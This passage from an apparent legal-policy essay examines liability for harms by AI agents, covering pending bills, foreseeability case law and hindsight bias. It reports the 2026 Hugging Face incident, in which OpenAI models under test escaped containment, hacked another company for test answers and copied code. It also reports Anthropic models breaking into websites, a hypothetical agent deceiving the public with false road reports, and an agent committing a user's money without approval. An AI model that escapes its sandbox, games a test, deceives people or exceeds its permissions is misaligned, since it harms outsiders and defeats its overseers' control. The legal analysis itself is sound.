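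If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill also lets the victim recover damages from the company that deployed the system, which in the ambulance case would be the delivery company. Businesses would have a reason to check whether their AI supplier could survive a large judgment, although few businesses could cover a loss that had bankrupted a frontier developer.

The bill defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the developer in the ambulance case could not argue that false road reports were never part of its design. But to win on careless design, the family would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm". To win on inadequate warnings, it would have to show that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time. If nobody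 could have foreseen the false reports, both claims would probably fail. Plaintiffs need not propose an alternative when a design is "manifestly unreasonable", but the bill does not define that phrase.

The claim for a dangerous defect gives the family a better chance, because only the use has to be foreseeable, and planning delivery routes is plainly a foreseeable use. The family would still have to persuade the court that the agent was defective and that the defect was the proximate cause of the death, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. Courts often use foreseeability to decide both questions. One judge might find an agent that deceives the public defective regardless of what anyone had foreseen, while another might borrow the risk-benefit test from the 1998 restatement, which considers only foreseeable risks, and dismiss the claim.

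The bill deals poorly with unreleased models. Its tests for design and for dangerous defects apply to the product as it was at the time of "sale or distribution", and the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face was still inside the company. Hugging Face might therefore struggle to bring a claim under either test, even though the bill's definition of a developer covers companies that build systems for their own use.

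The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm had already happened. Most statutes give companies a chance to adjust their conduct first. Congress would instead be acting like judges who announce a new rule and apply it to the defendant in front of them. This helps existing victims but cannot make past conduct safer. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page lists the bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

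Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has proposed a stricter liability rule. According to Targeted News Service, she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties, such as the patient in the ambulance, to sue developers. As Stanciuc describes it, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

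The family would then not need to find a test that the developer should have run. It might still have to show that someone could have foreseen this type of harm, because strict liability does not remove that requirement by itself. The tannery in *Cambridge Water* escaped strict liability because the harm was not foreseeable. If Congress wants developers to pay for harms that nobody could have anticipated, it has to write that into the statute.

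### Fixing what the developer must have known

Hacking laws show most clearly why legislators might need to change the mental state that a claim requires. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that an agent may break into a server because that is the fastest way to finish its task, while the company running the agent does not know. The break-in then causes damage, but nobody has the intention that the law requires.

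This has become a practical problem. Dickinson Wright's lawyers report that OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about things its agents did, such as getting past access controls with exposed passwords and injecting commands into databases. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer access law. Computer access laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct too.

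On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Under the bill, as MeriTalk summarises it, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either one.

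The words "had reason to know" apply to the agent's ability to hack, not to any particular attack. In the Hugging Face case, the escaped model took answers to a hacking test, so OpenAI could hardly deny having reason to know that its models might be able to hack. Nobody would have to prove that the company expected this model to escape or to choose this victim. The court would go straight to the question of whether the safeguards were reasonable.

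The test therefore works well for an unexpected attack by a known hacker, but much less well for an ability that nobody had reason to suspect. A developer that never looked for hacking skills could also claim ignorance, and a court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have looked.

The bill is also limited to hacking. The agent in the ambulance case may have posted its false reports through an ordinary account without hacking anything, in which case the new law would not help the family. Legislators who respond to one incident with a narrow rule can address that incident precisely, but the rule may not cover the next unexpected harm.

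Criminal penalties raise a separate objection. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at an October panel in Washington warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent did something unlawful. Crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, though recklessness is sometimes enough. The "had reason to know" standard is closer to carelessness, which is a common basis for damages but a much less common one for prison. Congress could keep the phrase for civil suits and require actual knowledge for prosecutions.

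The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright's lawyers wrote about it on 9 November. They noted that the United States still had no federal statute on liability for AI agents.

### Contracts for customers, another rule for catastrophes

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier companies as entities, wants statutes to narrow tort law. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that software has flourished in America partly because its makers could disclaim liability in their contracts. No statute protects this arrangement. Judges and scholars built modern strict product liability largely without legislation, and judges could extend it to AI in the same way. Ball therefore considers doing nothing the riskiest course for developers, since only a statute could reverse a line of court decisions against them.

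Ball would have developers and their business customers divide foreseeable losses by contract. AI systems acting for each side would negotiate terms that depend on the risk. A florist automating routine work might get generous coverage for its losses, while a hospital would get less. Legislators would set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and require developers to publish basic information about their models. The law would shield developers that took part from tort claims. Ball thinks customers would do better with guaranteed compensation than with lawsuits, which he compares to a casino.

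Dickinson Wright's lawyers describe a large AI provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under the AI LEAD Act, terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability would be unenforceable. Ball concedes that consumers now have little or no power to negotiate over software, but hopes automated negotiation and competition would give them some.

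A harder problem is that the patient in the ambulance signed no contract. In a reply published with Ball's essay, a reader argues that the main dispute over AI liability concerns injured strangers, and that contracts between developers and customers do little to settle it. Ball suggests that contracts could set aside money to compensate third parties. But the developer and the delivery company would decide how much, and they would have little reason to be generous if a statute had already barred the family from suing. Legislators would have to set a minimum, which means estimating in advance what harm to strangers will cost.

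Weil and Arnold (2025) accept much of Ball's case for contracts in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about frontier models. They would let developers, users and the companies between them divide liability largely as they choose. They make an exception for harm to third parties, who have no contract through which to bargain. They think the case for tort liability is strongest for such harm and for extreme risks.

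Ball agrees that catastrophes need a separate rule, but he doubts that liability is the right one. His contracts would not suit harms such as an accidental pandemic that began with a drug company's AI-assisted research. He argues that managers tend not to think about losses that large, so the threat of a lawsuit changes little. He suggests technical standards aimed narrowly at catastrophic risk, or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

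Weil and Arnold reply that officials setting standards must know early which precautions work, and that hardly anyone knows this for the most extreme risks. Under liability, the company chooses the precautions, and the court judges them later with more evidence. They also expect few wasteful lawsuits over catastrophes, because such events would be rare and easy to recognise.

Much of this disagreement depends on the size of the harm. Weil and Arnold have the better argument when the developer could pay for the harm. When the harm would bankrupt the developer, Ball's standards would work better, unless near misses are frequent enough for Weil's punitive damages to make up the difference.

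### Shields for developers that comply

Some legislators would protect developers that follow safety rules. In Illinois, SB 3444 would have protected them from liability for the largest harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish detailed safety and transparency plans, and it must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

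OpenAI supported the bill as a step towards a consistent national framework, with penalties for developers that broke the rules. Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It backed a rival bill that would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents.

Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that carelessly failed to notice a danger would usually not be reckless, so SB 3444 would have protected it. The shield would have made no difference when a harm was unforeseeable, because the developer would not have been liable under negligence law anyway. Its main effect would have been on catastrophes that the developer should have foreseen but did not.

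Oddly, the threshold also means that a developer could owe less for injuring more people. If each serious injury costs $1 million, a careless developer that injures 99 people could owe $99 million, while one that injures 100 would owe nothing. Frontier developers could afford to pay for many harms just above the threshold, so the shield would remove the threat of a lawsuit in cases where it might have deterred carelessness. In the ambulance case, the single victim's family could still sue, but if false road reports had stopped ambulances across a whole city and killed hundreds, the victims' families could not.

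Other proposals offer different protection. California's SB 813, proposed in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, which could use the certificate as a defence in some injury and property cases. The RISE Act of 2025, a U.S. Senate bill, would give developers immunity from some claims over errors that arise when professionals, such as doctors, use their products, but not from claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Ball describes two broader versions. In one, developers would accept a central regulator in exchange for protection from lawsuits. In the other, they would earn that protection by following best practices written by the industry or a standards body.

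All of these depend on what the rule-writers knew. Suppose a developer has met every standard, and its researchers then discover a hazard that the standards do not mention. The hazard has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. A $20 million fix would remove the hazard. A developer that expected to pay for the harm would buy the fix, but one with a complete shield from liability would save $20 million by doing nothing. A shield that excludes recklessness, as the Illinois bill did, would give this developer a reason to act, but it would not give one to a company whose researchers had never looked for hazards.

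Weil and Arnold make this objection in general terms, warning that a shield greatly weakens the incentive to take any precaution the rules do not expressly require. They also consider it historically unusual to grant a shield in exchange for duties as light as transparency and outside verification. Developers can already point to their compliance as evidence of reasonable care.

Defenders of shields can reasonably reply that companies that fear lawsuits may avoid investigating their own models, as Ramakrishnan argues. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains that immunity, in principle, encourages companies to be fully open about their practices. Regulators might then learn of new hazards sooner and update the standards. Ball adds that voluntary best practices need not lock in current safety methods, because a startup with a better idea can ignore them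 and rely on its insurance.

However, legislators can require audits and disclosure without giving up lawsuits. Illinois did so in the same year with a separate bill, SB 315, which mandates yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Developers may be less candid when ordered to disclose than when promised immunity, but nobody has yet compared the two for AI.

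A narrower shield could meet part of the objection. Under the AI LEAD Act, breaking a safety rule makes a product defective only "with respect to the risks sought to be reduced" by that rule. A court may consider compliance for the same risks but need not treat it as conclusive. A legislature could put a similar limit on the shield by protecting a compliant developer only against claims about hazards that the standards address. The developer with the new $10 billion hazard would then have to pay for the harm, so it would buy the fix. Developers would get less certainty than they want, and courts would have to decide whether a new accident involves a risk that the standards cover.

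### Statutes that send the question back to court

Legislators who want to settle the hard cases still draft bills around the terms that make those cases difficult to decide. The AI LEAD Act relies on "reasonable care" and "foreseeable risks", and the AI Agent Accountability Act on reasonable safeguards. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a nearly 300-page draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. A judge applying any of these would face much the same question about the ambulance as a judge with no statute.

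Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new and complex situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The two positions are compatible because Congress can choose strict liability and leave the remaining questions to judges.

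Legislators can also keep the word "foreseeable" and still decide a great deal by specifying what the developer had to foresee. The existing texts give several answers:

| Rule | What the developer must have known or been able to foresee | What the court still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Whatever ordinary California law requires | Almost everything, except whether the AI's autonomy excuses the defendant |
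| AI LEAD Act, careless design | The risk of harm | Whether a reasonable alternative design existed |
| AI LEAD Act, dangerous defect | The way someone used or misused the system | What counts as a defect, and how far liability extends |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | The agent's ability to hack | Whether the safeguards were reasonable |

It is much easier to show that a developer could have foreseen one of an AI system's abilities or uses than the particular chain of events that led to harm. If legislators base liability on whether the ability or use was foreseeable, they can cover many surprising accidents without claiming to have predicted them.

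A statute can also assign the burden of proof. The AI LEAD Act puts it on the injured person, who must show that her case is more likely true than not. If the experts in the ambulance case are evenly divided over whether anyone could have foreseen the false reports, the family loses its design claim. A one-line amendment requiring the developer to prove that the risk was unforeseeable would reverse the result on the same evidence.

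A legislature may be unable to pass a liability statute unless the wording is vague. A senator who trusts juries and a senator who fears them can both vote for "reasonable safeguards", since each can hope that the courts will read the phrase their way. But the first people to sue then have to pay lawyers for years to find out what the statute means, and developers have to choose their safeguards before anyone knows.

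## How specifically must a harm have been foreseeable?

Under negligence law and most forms of strict liability, a court has to decide whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm. The answer often depends on how specifically the court describes the harm. Almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described as broadly as "somebody got hurt", and hardly any is if it is described in every detail.

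In *Hines v. Morrow* (1922), a Texas case, a railway had let a deep mudhole form at a road crossing, and a truck got stuck in it. A man was helping to tow it out when his wooden leg sank into the mud. Before he could get clear, a loop of the tow rope caught his other leg and broke it. The railway argued that nobody could have foreseen such a freakish accident. The man's lawyers said that he was using the road lawfully, slipped into a hole the railway had carelessly left there, and hurt himself getting out. Both accounts were accurate, and the man won.

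Accidents involving AI agents can lead to the same argument. In the ambulance example, the developer would stress the false reports of closed roads, and the family would say that anyone could have foreseen an agent deceiving people to reach its goal.

### How courts have chosen the description

The most famous American case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Helen Palsgraf was standing on a station platform in New York when two railway guards helped a man board a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his arms. The parcel contained fireworks, but nothing about its appearance showed this. The fireworks exploded, and heavy scales some distance away fell on her. A jury found for her, but New York's highest court reversed the verdict four to three.

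Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge, reasoned that the guards might have been careless towards the man with the parcel, but that nobody could have seen any danger to a woman standing so far away. The railway therefore owed her no duty. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that a careless person owes a duty to everyone, and that courts should limit liability by asking whether the carelessness was a proximate cause of the injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes how American courts still disagree about whether foreseeability belongs to duty or to proximate cause. This matters because judges decide duty, while juries usually decide proximate cause. A judge who finds the harm too unexpected for a duty to exist can end the case before a jury hears it.

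Cardozo was concerned with who might get hurt, while two later cases, both about one fire in Sydney Harbour, concerned the kind of damage. In October 1951 engineers on a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into the water, and it drifted to a wharf where a company called Morts Dock was repairing a ship. The dock's manager stopped the welding, made some enquiries, concluded that the oil would not burn on open water and let the work resume. Two days after the spill, hot metal from the welding set fire to floating cotton waste, which ignited the oil. The fire badly damaged the wharf and two ships.

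Morts Dock sued the company that had chartered the *Wagon Mound*. The trial judge found that the charterer could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. But the oil had also fouled the dock's slipways, which anyone could have foreseen. Under an English rule from 1921, a careless defendant who could foresee some damage had to pay for all the direct consequences. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected that rule. The charterer did not have to pay for the fire, because fire was a different kind of damage from fouling.

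The owners of the two ships then sued over the same fire, and in 1966 they won. This time the trial judge had found that the ship's engineers would have considered a fire possible but very unlikely. Lord Reid reasoned that a sensible person ignores a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of avoiding it. Although the probability of a fire (P in the Hand formula) was tiny, the burden of preventing it (B) was about zero, because stopping the spill would have cost nothing and would have saved the oil.

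The two cases came out differently partly because the plaintiffs had different interests. Morts Dock had been welding above the oil. If it had argued that anyone could foresee a fire, it would have admitted its own carelessness, which at that time completely defeated a claim in New South Wales. The shipowners could make that argument without admitting any carelessness. A court's finding about what an industry could have foreseen therefore depends on what evidence the parties have an interest in presenting. A business that runs its own AI agents might be similarly reluctant, as a plaintiff, to argue that everyone knew such agents could cause serious harm.

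In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the injury happened in an unexpected way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break, leaving an open manhole under a canvas shelter with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went exploring with one of the lamps, and it fell into the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded, and he fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because the workers should have foreseen that a child might play with a lamp and get burned. It made no difference that the burns came from an explosion instead of spilled paraffin.

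English judges did not always apply this reasoning so generously. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals. It splashed nobody, but a minute or two later the cover reacted to the heat and the vat erupted over a man nearby. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but rejected the man's claim, because nobody at the time knew that the cover could react in this way. The judges could have described this accident as broadly as the boy's, since both victims were burned by something hot and obviously dangerous, but they chose a narrower description.

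The American Law Institute's restatement on physical and emotional harm offers a more principled way to choose. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In its example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, not because she might drop it, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

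This works well if everyone agrees about why the conduct was careless, but in the ambulance example they might not. The patient's death falls within the risk if releasing the agent was careless because the agent might deceive outsiders, but it looks more like the broken toe if the release was careless only because the agent might send drivers the wrong way. Under Section 29, the argument is less about the accident and more about the developer's safety testing, where there is at least some evidence of which dangers people had in mind.

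### Abungu's test for AI agents

Abungu, a researcher affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, argues that if a type of harm was foreseeable, a developer should not be excused because the harm came about in an unexpected way. He reasons that developers chose the unpredictability. They could build simpler systems, such as decision trees, whose reasoning people can follow, but they choose large neural networks because these perform better. They also let agents work out their own methods because that makes agents more useful. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices" and thinks it would be unfair to let a developer use unpredictability as a defense when it accepted that unpredictability in exchange for better performance.

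One objection is that AI companies spend heavily on research into how their models work, which suggests that they care about predictability. Abungu replies that the companies are trying to fix a problem they created, and that this research comes second to performance. Another objection is that the whole industry builds models this way. He answers, correctly, that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

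His argument about the alternatives is weaker. No decision tree can do what a frontier model does, so the developer's choice is whether to build such a model at all. Building one is careless only if the dangers outweigh the benefits, which a jury considers when it decides whether the developer breached its duty of care. A developer can knowingly accept some unpredictability and still have acted reasonably.

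Abungu proposes a test for personal injury suits against developers of autonomous agents. The judge would treat the injury as foreseeable if it resulted from misuse of the agent, a malfunction, or misalignment, which means that the agent acted against what people intended. The plaintiff would not have to show that anyone could have predicted how the injury came about, or to trace it to a particular design choice.

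The effect would depend on the state. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have already stopped considering foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there is a strong policy reason against one, and Abungu would let them reject a duty only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. The test would matter most in states like New York, where judges look closely at the facts of each case. It would probably matter less in California, where the largest developers are based, because the state's highest court held in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011) that judges should decide duty by considering broad categories of conduct and harm.

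Abungu gives the example of a hospital that lets an agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state where courts examine the details of what happened, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated the unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the mistake, and the judge might dismiss the case. Under Abungu's test, the death is a personal injury caused by a malfunction, so the developer owed a duty and the case continues.

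The family could still lose. Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause as they are, because he thinks juries should consider the facts of each accident and that the existing rules treat both sides fairly. He also notes that plaintiffs sometimes lose on proximate cause because the injury came about through an unexpected chain of events. His test ensures that a jury hears the developer's argument about the unusual interaction, but the jury might accept it. Weil goes further and would have courts take a broad view of foreseeability when they decide proximate cause too.

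Abungu's categories are also so broad that it is hard to think of an injury from an agent that would fall outside them. For such injuries, his test has almost the same effect as removing foreseeability from duty, and a court persuaded by his argument could remove it openly, as Arizona's has.

### Dividing the fault

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that a broad description of the harm helps to establish that somebody owed a duty, but objects that it cannot divide the fault among several parties. If it is foreseeable that agents sometimes misbehave, the developer could foresee it, and so could the business that deployed the agent and perhaps the person who used it. All of them may have owed a duty, and the court still has to decide how much each should pay.

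One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not afford it, and after the organisers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. It was easy to foresee that an agent might exceed its instructions, but this does not settle whether Heyneman or the company behind the agent should bear the loss.

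Yao would have courts decide by reading the interaction log, which records what the user asked for and what the agent did. For the particular step that caused the harm, the court would consider four questions:

- Had a person given the agent an overall goal?
- Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the agent's permissions?
- Was the act risky, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

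In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a way of reaching the goal Heyneman had set, but he never approved it. The companies that let the agent make such a large commitment without checking with him would be mainly at fault. If he had knowingly let the agent spend his money as it chose, he would bear some of the fault.

But if the log shows that the agent abandoned the user's goal for another one, Yao holds the developer, not the user, strictly liable for a defective design. Yao compares the agent to an employee who leaves work to pursue a purpose of his own, which courts call a frolic. The employer is not liable for what the employee does on a frolic, and Yao puts the user in the employer's place.

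Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* uses the same doctrine but reaches nearly the opposite result. Weil considers what would happen if the law treated an AI system as its developer's employee. The developer would be liable for misconduct in the course of an assigned task, but probably not if the model was pursuing a goal it had picked up in training that the developer never intended. Someone therefore has to decide who the employer is before using the comparison with employment to settle who should pay.

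The log also has limits. It can record what the agent did and what the user approved, but not what the developer should have expected when it designed the system. Yao still relies on foreseeability for that, because the developer's duty is to add checks where high-risk steps are foreseeable. Companies also control the logs, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or self-serving. That would give companies a reason to keep good ones. In the hospital case, a court could use Abungu's test to decide whether the family may proceed and the log to divide the fault between the developer and the hospital.

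### Judging precautions after the event

Jurors know that the harm happened, and this affects what they think people should have foreseen. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how large the effect is. They asked volunteers to consider a city that could pay for a bridge operator through the winter as a precaution against flooding. One group read the evidence as if at a hearing before the winter and decided whether the city should take the precaution. Another group read matching evidence as if at a trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take it. Under the instructions, the precaution was justified if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

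In the first group, which judged the decision beforehand, 24 percent thought the city should take the precaution. In the second, which knew about the flood, 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking it. A third group also learned of the flood but received instructions designed to counteract hindsight, which made no significant difference.

Part of the gap might come from the setting, since a budget hearing feels different from a trial with an injured plaintiff. A 1996 experiment by LaBine and LaBine avoided this problem by describing a therapist's treatment of a potentially dangerous patient and varying only what happened next. People were more likely to find the therapist negligent if the patient had become violent. In 1999, Hastie, Schkade and Payne also found a substantial hindsight effect when they asked adults eligible for jury service about a train derailment. Neither experiment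 repeated the flood study exactly, but together they suggest that its result was not peculiar to one scenario.

These experiments show that hindsight changes people's judgment, but not which judgment is right. The people who decided before the winter may have been too relaxed about floods. The results still count against leaving the hardest AI cases to juries, because jurors who have heard about a strange accident for a week will find it much easier to believe that the developer should have foreseen it. Abungu notes that courts try to judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. But if instructing jurors to do this does little to remove hindsight bias, his test would expose more developers to that bias by sending more cases to juries.

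Legislators can avoid the problem if they act before an accident, but they often act just after one. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that its commercial products use because it intended the models to stay inside an isolated test environment. The models were looking for the test answers and also copied private source code.

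Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the developers had not anticipated that the models would leave their test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says more generally that misaligned behaviour can lead to outcomes that developers "may not have anticipated".

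But OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that its staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in:

- Late May. Models under test reached the internet, and an internal team noticed, according to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.
- 27 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were communicating with each other in a way nobody had intended. Staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts.
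- 8 to 13 July. The main attack took place, and it was most intense in the last three days, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
- 19 to 21 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity, told Hugging Face the next day and went public the day after that, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

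OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Kamin and Rachlinski's result is a reason to take that qualification seriously, since the June alert looks far more ominous now than it did to whoever was on call. But hindsight does not explain everything, because staff saw the alert, investigated it and decided what to do about it at the time.

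Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm depends on the description:

| Description of the harm | Could OpenAI have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| A model harms someone outside the company | Yes |
| A model under test gets out and breaks into another company's systems | Probably. Klonick notes that researchers had warned of this for years, and by late May OpenAI knew that models had reached the internet |
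| A group of agents breaks into Hugging Face for the answers to a test | Doubtful, although staff had seen agents communicating in June |
| The exact sequence of events in July | No |

The older cases mostly support the second description. The guards in *Palsgraf* had no idea what was in the parcel, whereas OpenAI was running the test to find out how well its models could hack. If the models got out, anyone with computers connected to the internet was at risk. The damage was also of the expected kind, unlike the fire in the first *Wagon Mound* case, and under *Hughes* a court could ignore the odd way it happened. Section 29 leads to the same answer, since if running this test with few safeguards was careless, it was because the models might hack an outsider.

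Foreseeability depends on the date of the challenged decision as well as on how the harm is described. A plaintiff could challenge the decision to begin testing with reduced safeguards, or the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The later decision would be the better one to challenge, because OpenAI knew much more by then. The plaintiff could add, as Lord Reid might have, that pausing one test would have been little burden.

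Hugging Face would find it harder to prove that OpenAI had been careless. Within days of the disclosure, Weil thought it unclear whether relaxing the safeguards was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the value of learning what a less restricted model could do. He did not yet know about the warnings in May and June, which make Hugging Face's claim considerably stronger. Its loss may also be purely financial, which negligence law seldom covers.

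The newer proposals would be of limited help here. Abungu's test would not apply, because nobody suffered a personal injury. Yao's questions about the log are fairly easy to answer, because the agents were pursuing a goal OpenAI had set, by means it had not approved. OpenAI was both developer and user, so there is little fault to divide, although a court might assign some to Hugging Face if weaknesses in Hugging Face's security contributed.

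People who want different outcomes also describe the event differently. Klonick contrasts an account in which extraordinarily capable models fought their way out, which sounds unforeseeable, with one in which a company turned off its safeguards and contained its models badly, which sounds like ordinary carelessness. She thinks the evidence supports the second account and blames the first partly on OpenAI's interest in advertising how powerful its models are. OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That change could hurt OpenAI in court, because a plaintiff could cite earlier research on models that cheat at their tasks as well as earlier failures of containment.

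The next developer will find it harder to call such an escape unforeseeable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the AFP news agency that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three websites during tests.

### The lawsuits over the incident

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that companies should be accountable for such mistakes but that Hugging Face would not take legal action at that time. A court may therefore never decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

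Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued instead on 29 September 2026. LASST filed in San Francisco Superior Court and alleges that roughly 700 agents took part in the break-in (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices, and on the state's computer access statute (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). AB 316 has removed the defence that the AI acted on its own, so LASST does not need to argue against it.

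LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. This is harder to prove than negligence, because it isn't enough that OpenAI should have known. The warnings in May and June are the obvious evidence, but whether they are enough again depends on how specifically the harm is described. OpenAI's staff knew that models had reached the internet. They may not have known that the models would enter anyone's systems, let alone Hugging Face's. The court would have to decide which of these things LASST must prove they knew.

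The court might dismiss the case before it gets that far. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct, and the agents did not break into LASST. The nonprofit argues that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), but that association had spent staff time helping its members deal with an insurer's policy. A judge may think publicising a hack is too close to an AI safety group's normal work to count as a loss.

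OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the hack "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST is asking for an injunction, a court order about future conduct, instead of damages. Foreseeability is much less of an obstacle to this, because the court would consider whether OpenAI might do the same thing again, and after July nobody can claim that a repeat is unimaginable. However, the order has to describe what it forbids. LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. That is already illegal, and OpenAI could say after another escape that it had not acted knowingly. An order requiring particular precautions during tests would be more useful, but the judge would then be writing safety rules for a frontier developer on the evidence of one incident.

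Lotz reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a broader request on 28 September, asking a court to pause OpenAI's development of its technology. The request appears to be part of the state's existing suit in Highlands County. Its complaint invokes a state consumer protection statute and the common law, and refers to ChatGPT's users in Florida, including tens of thousands of children under 13. A judge could find that OpenAI had broken that statute without deciding whether anyone could have foreseen the hack, but stopping all development would be a drastic remedy for harm to consumers.

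Neither court appears to have ruled on these requests by early December 2026.

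## Who should pay when nobody could have known of the hazard?

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before the July break-in, but a company may also sell a product that nobody, however expert, could have known was dangerous. Negligence law leaves the loss with the injured person because the company did nothing careless, and strict liability for dangerous activities usually does the same. In product liability law, however, some judges and legislators have decided the maker should pay anyway. New Jersey's highest court took that position in 1982 and largely abandoned it two years later. European legislators faced the same choice in 1985, and their revised rules, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026.

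### Asbestos and grey teeth

The plaintiffs in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) were pipefitters, electricians and other workers who had spent years around asbestos insulation, some since the 1930s, or their surviving families. They sued the makers for failing to warn the workers. The makers answered that until the 1960s nobody could have known that the low concentrations these workers breathed were harmful. The New Jersey Supreme Court assumed that this was true and ruled that it was no defence.

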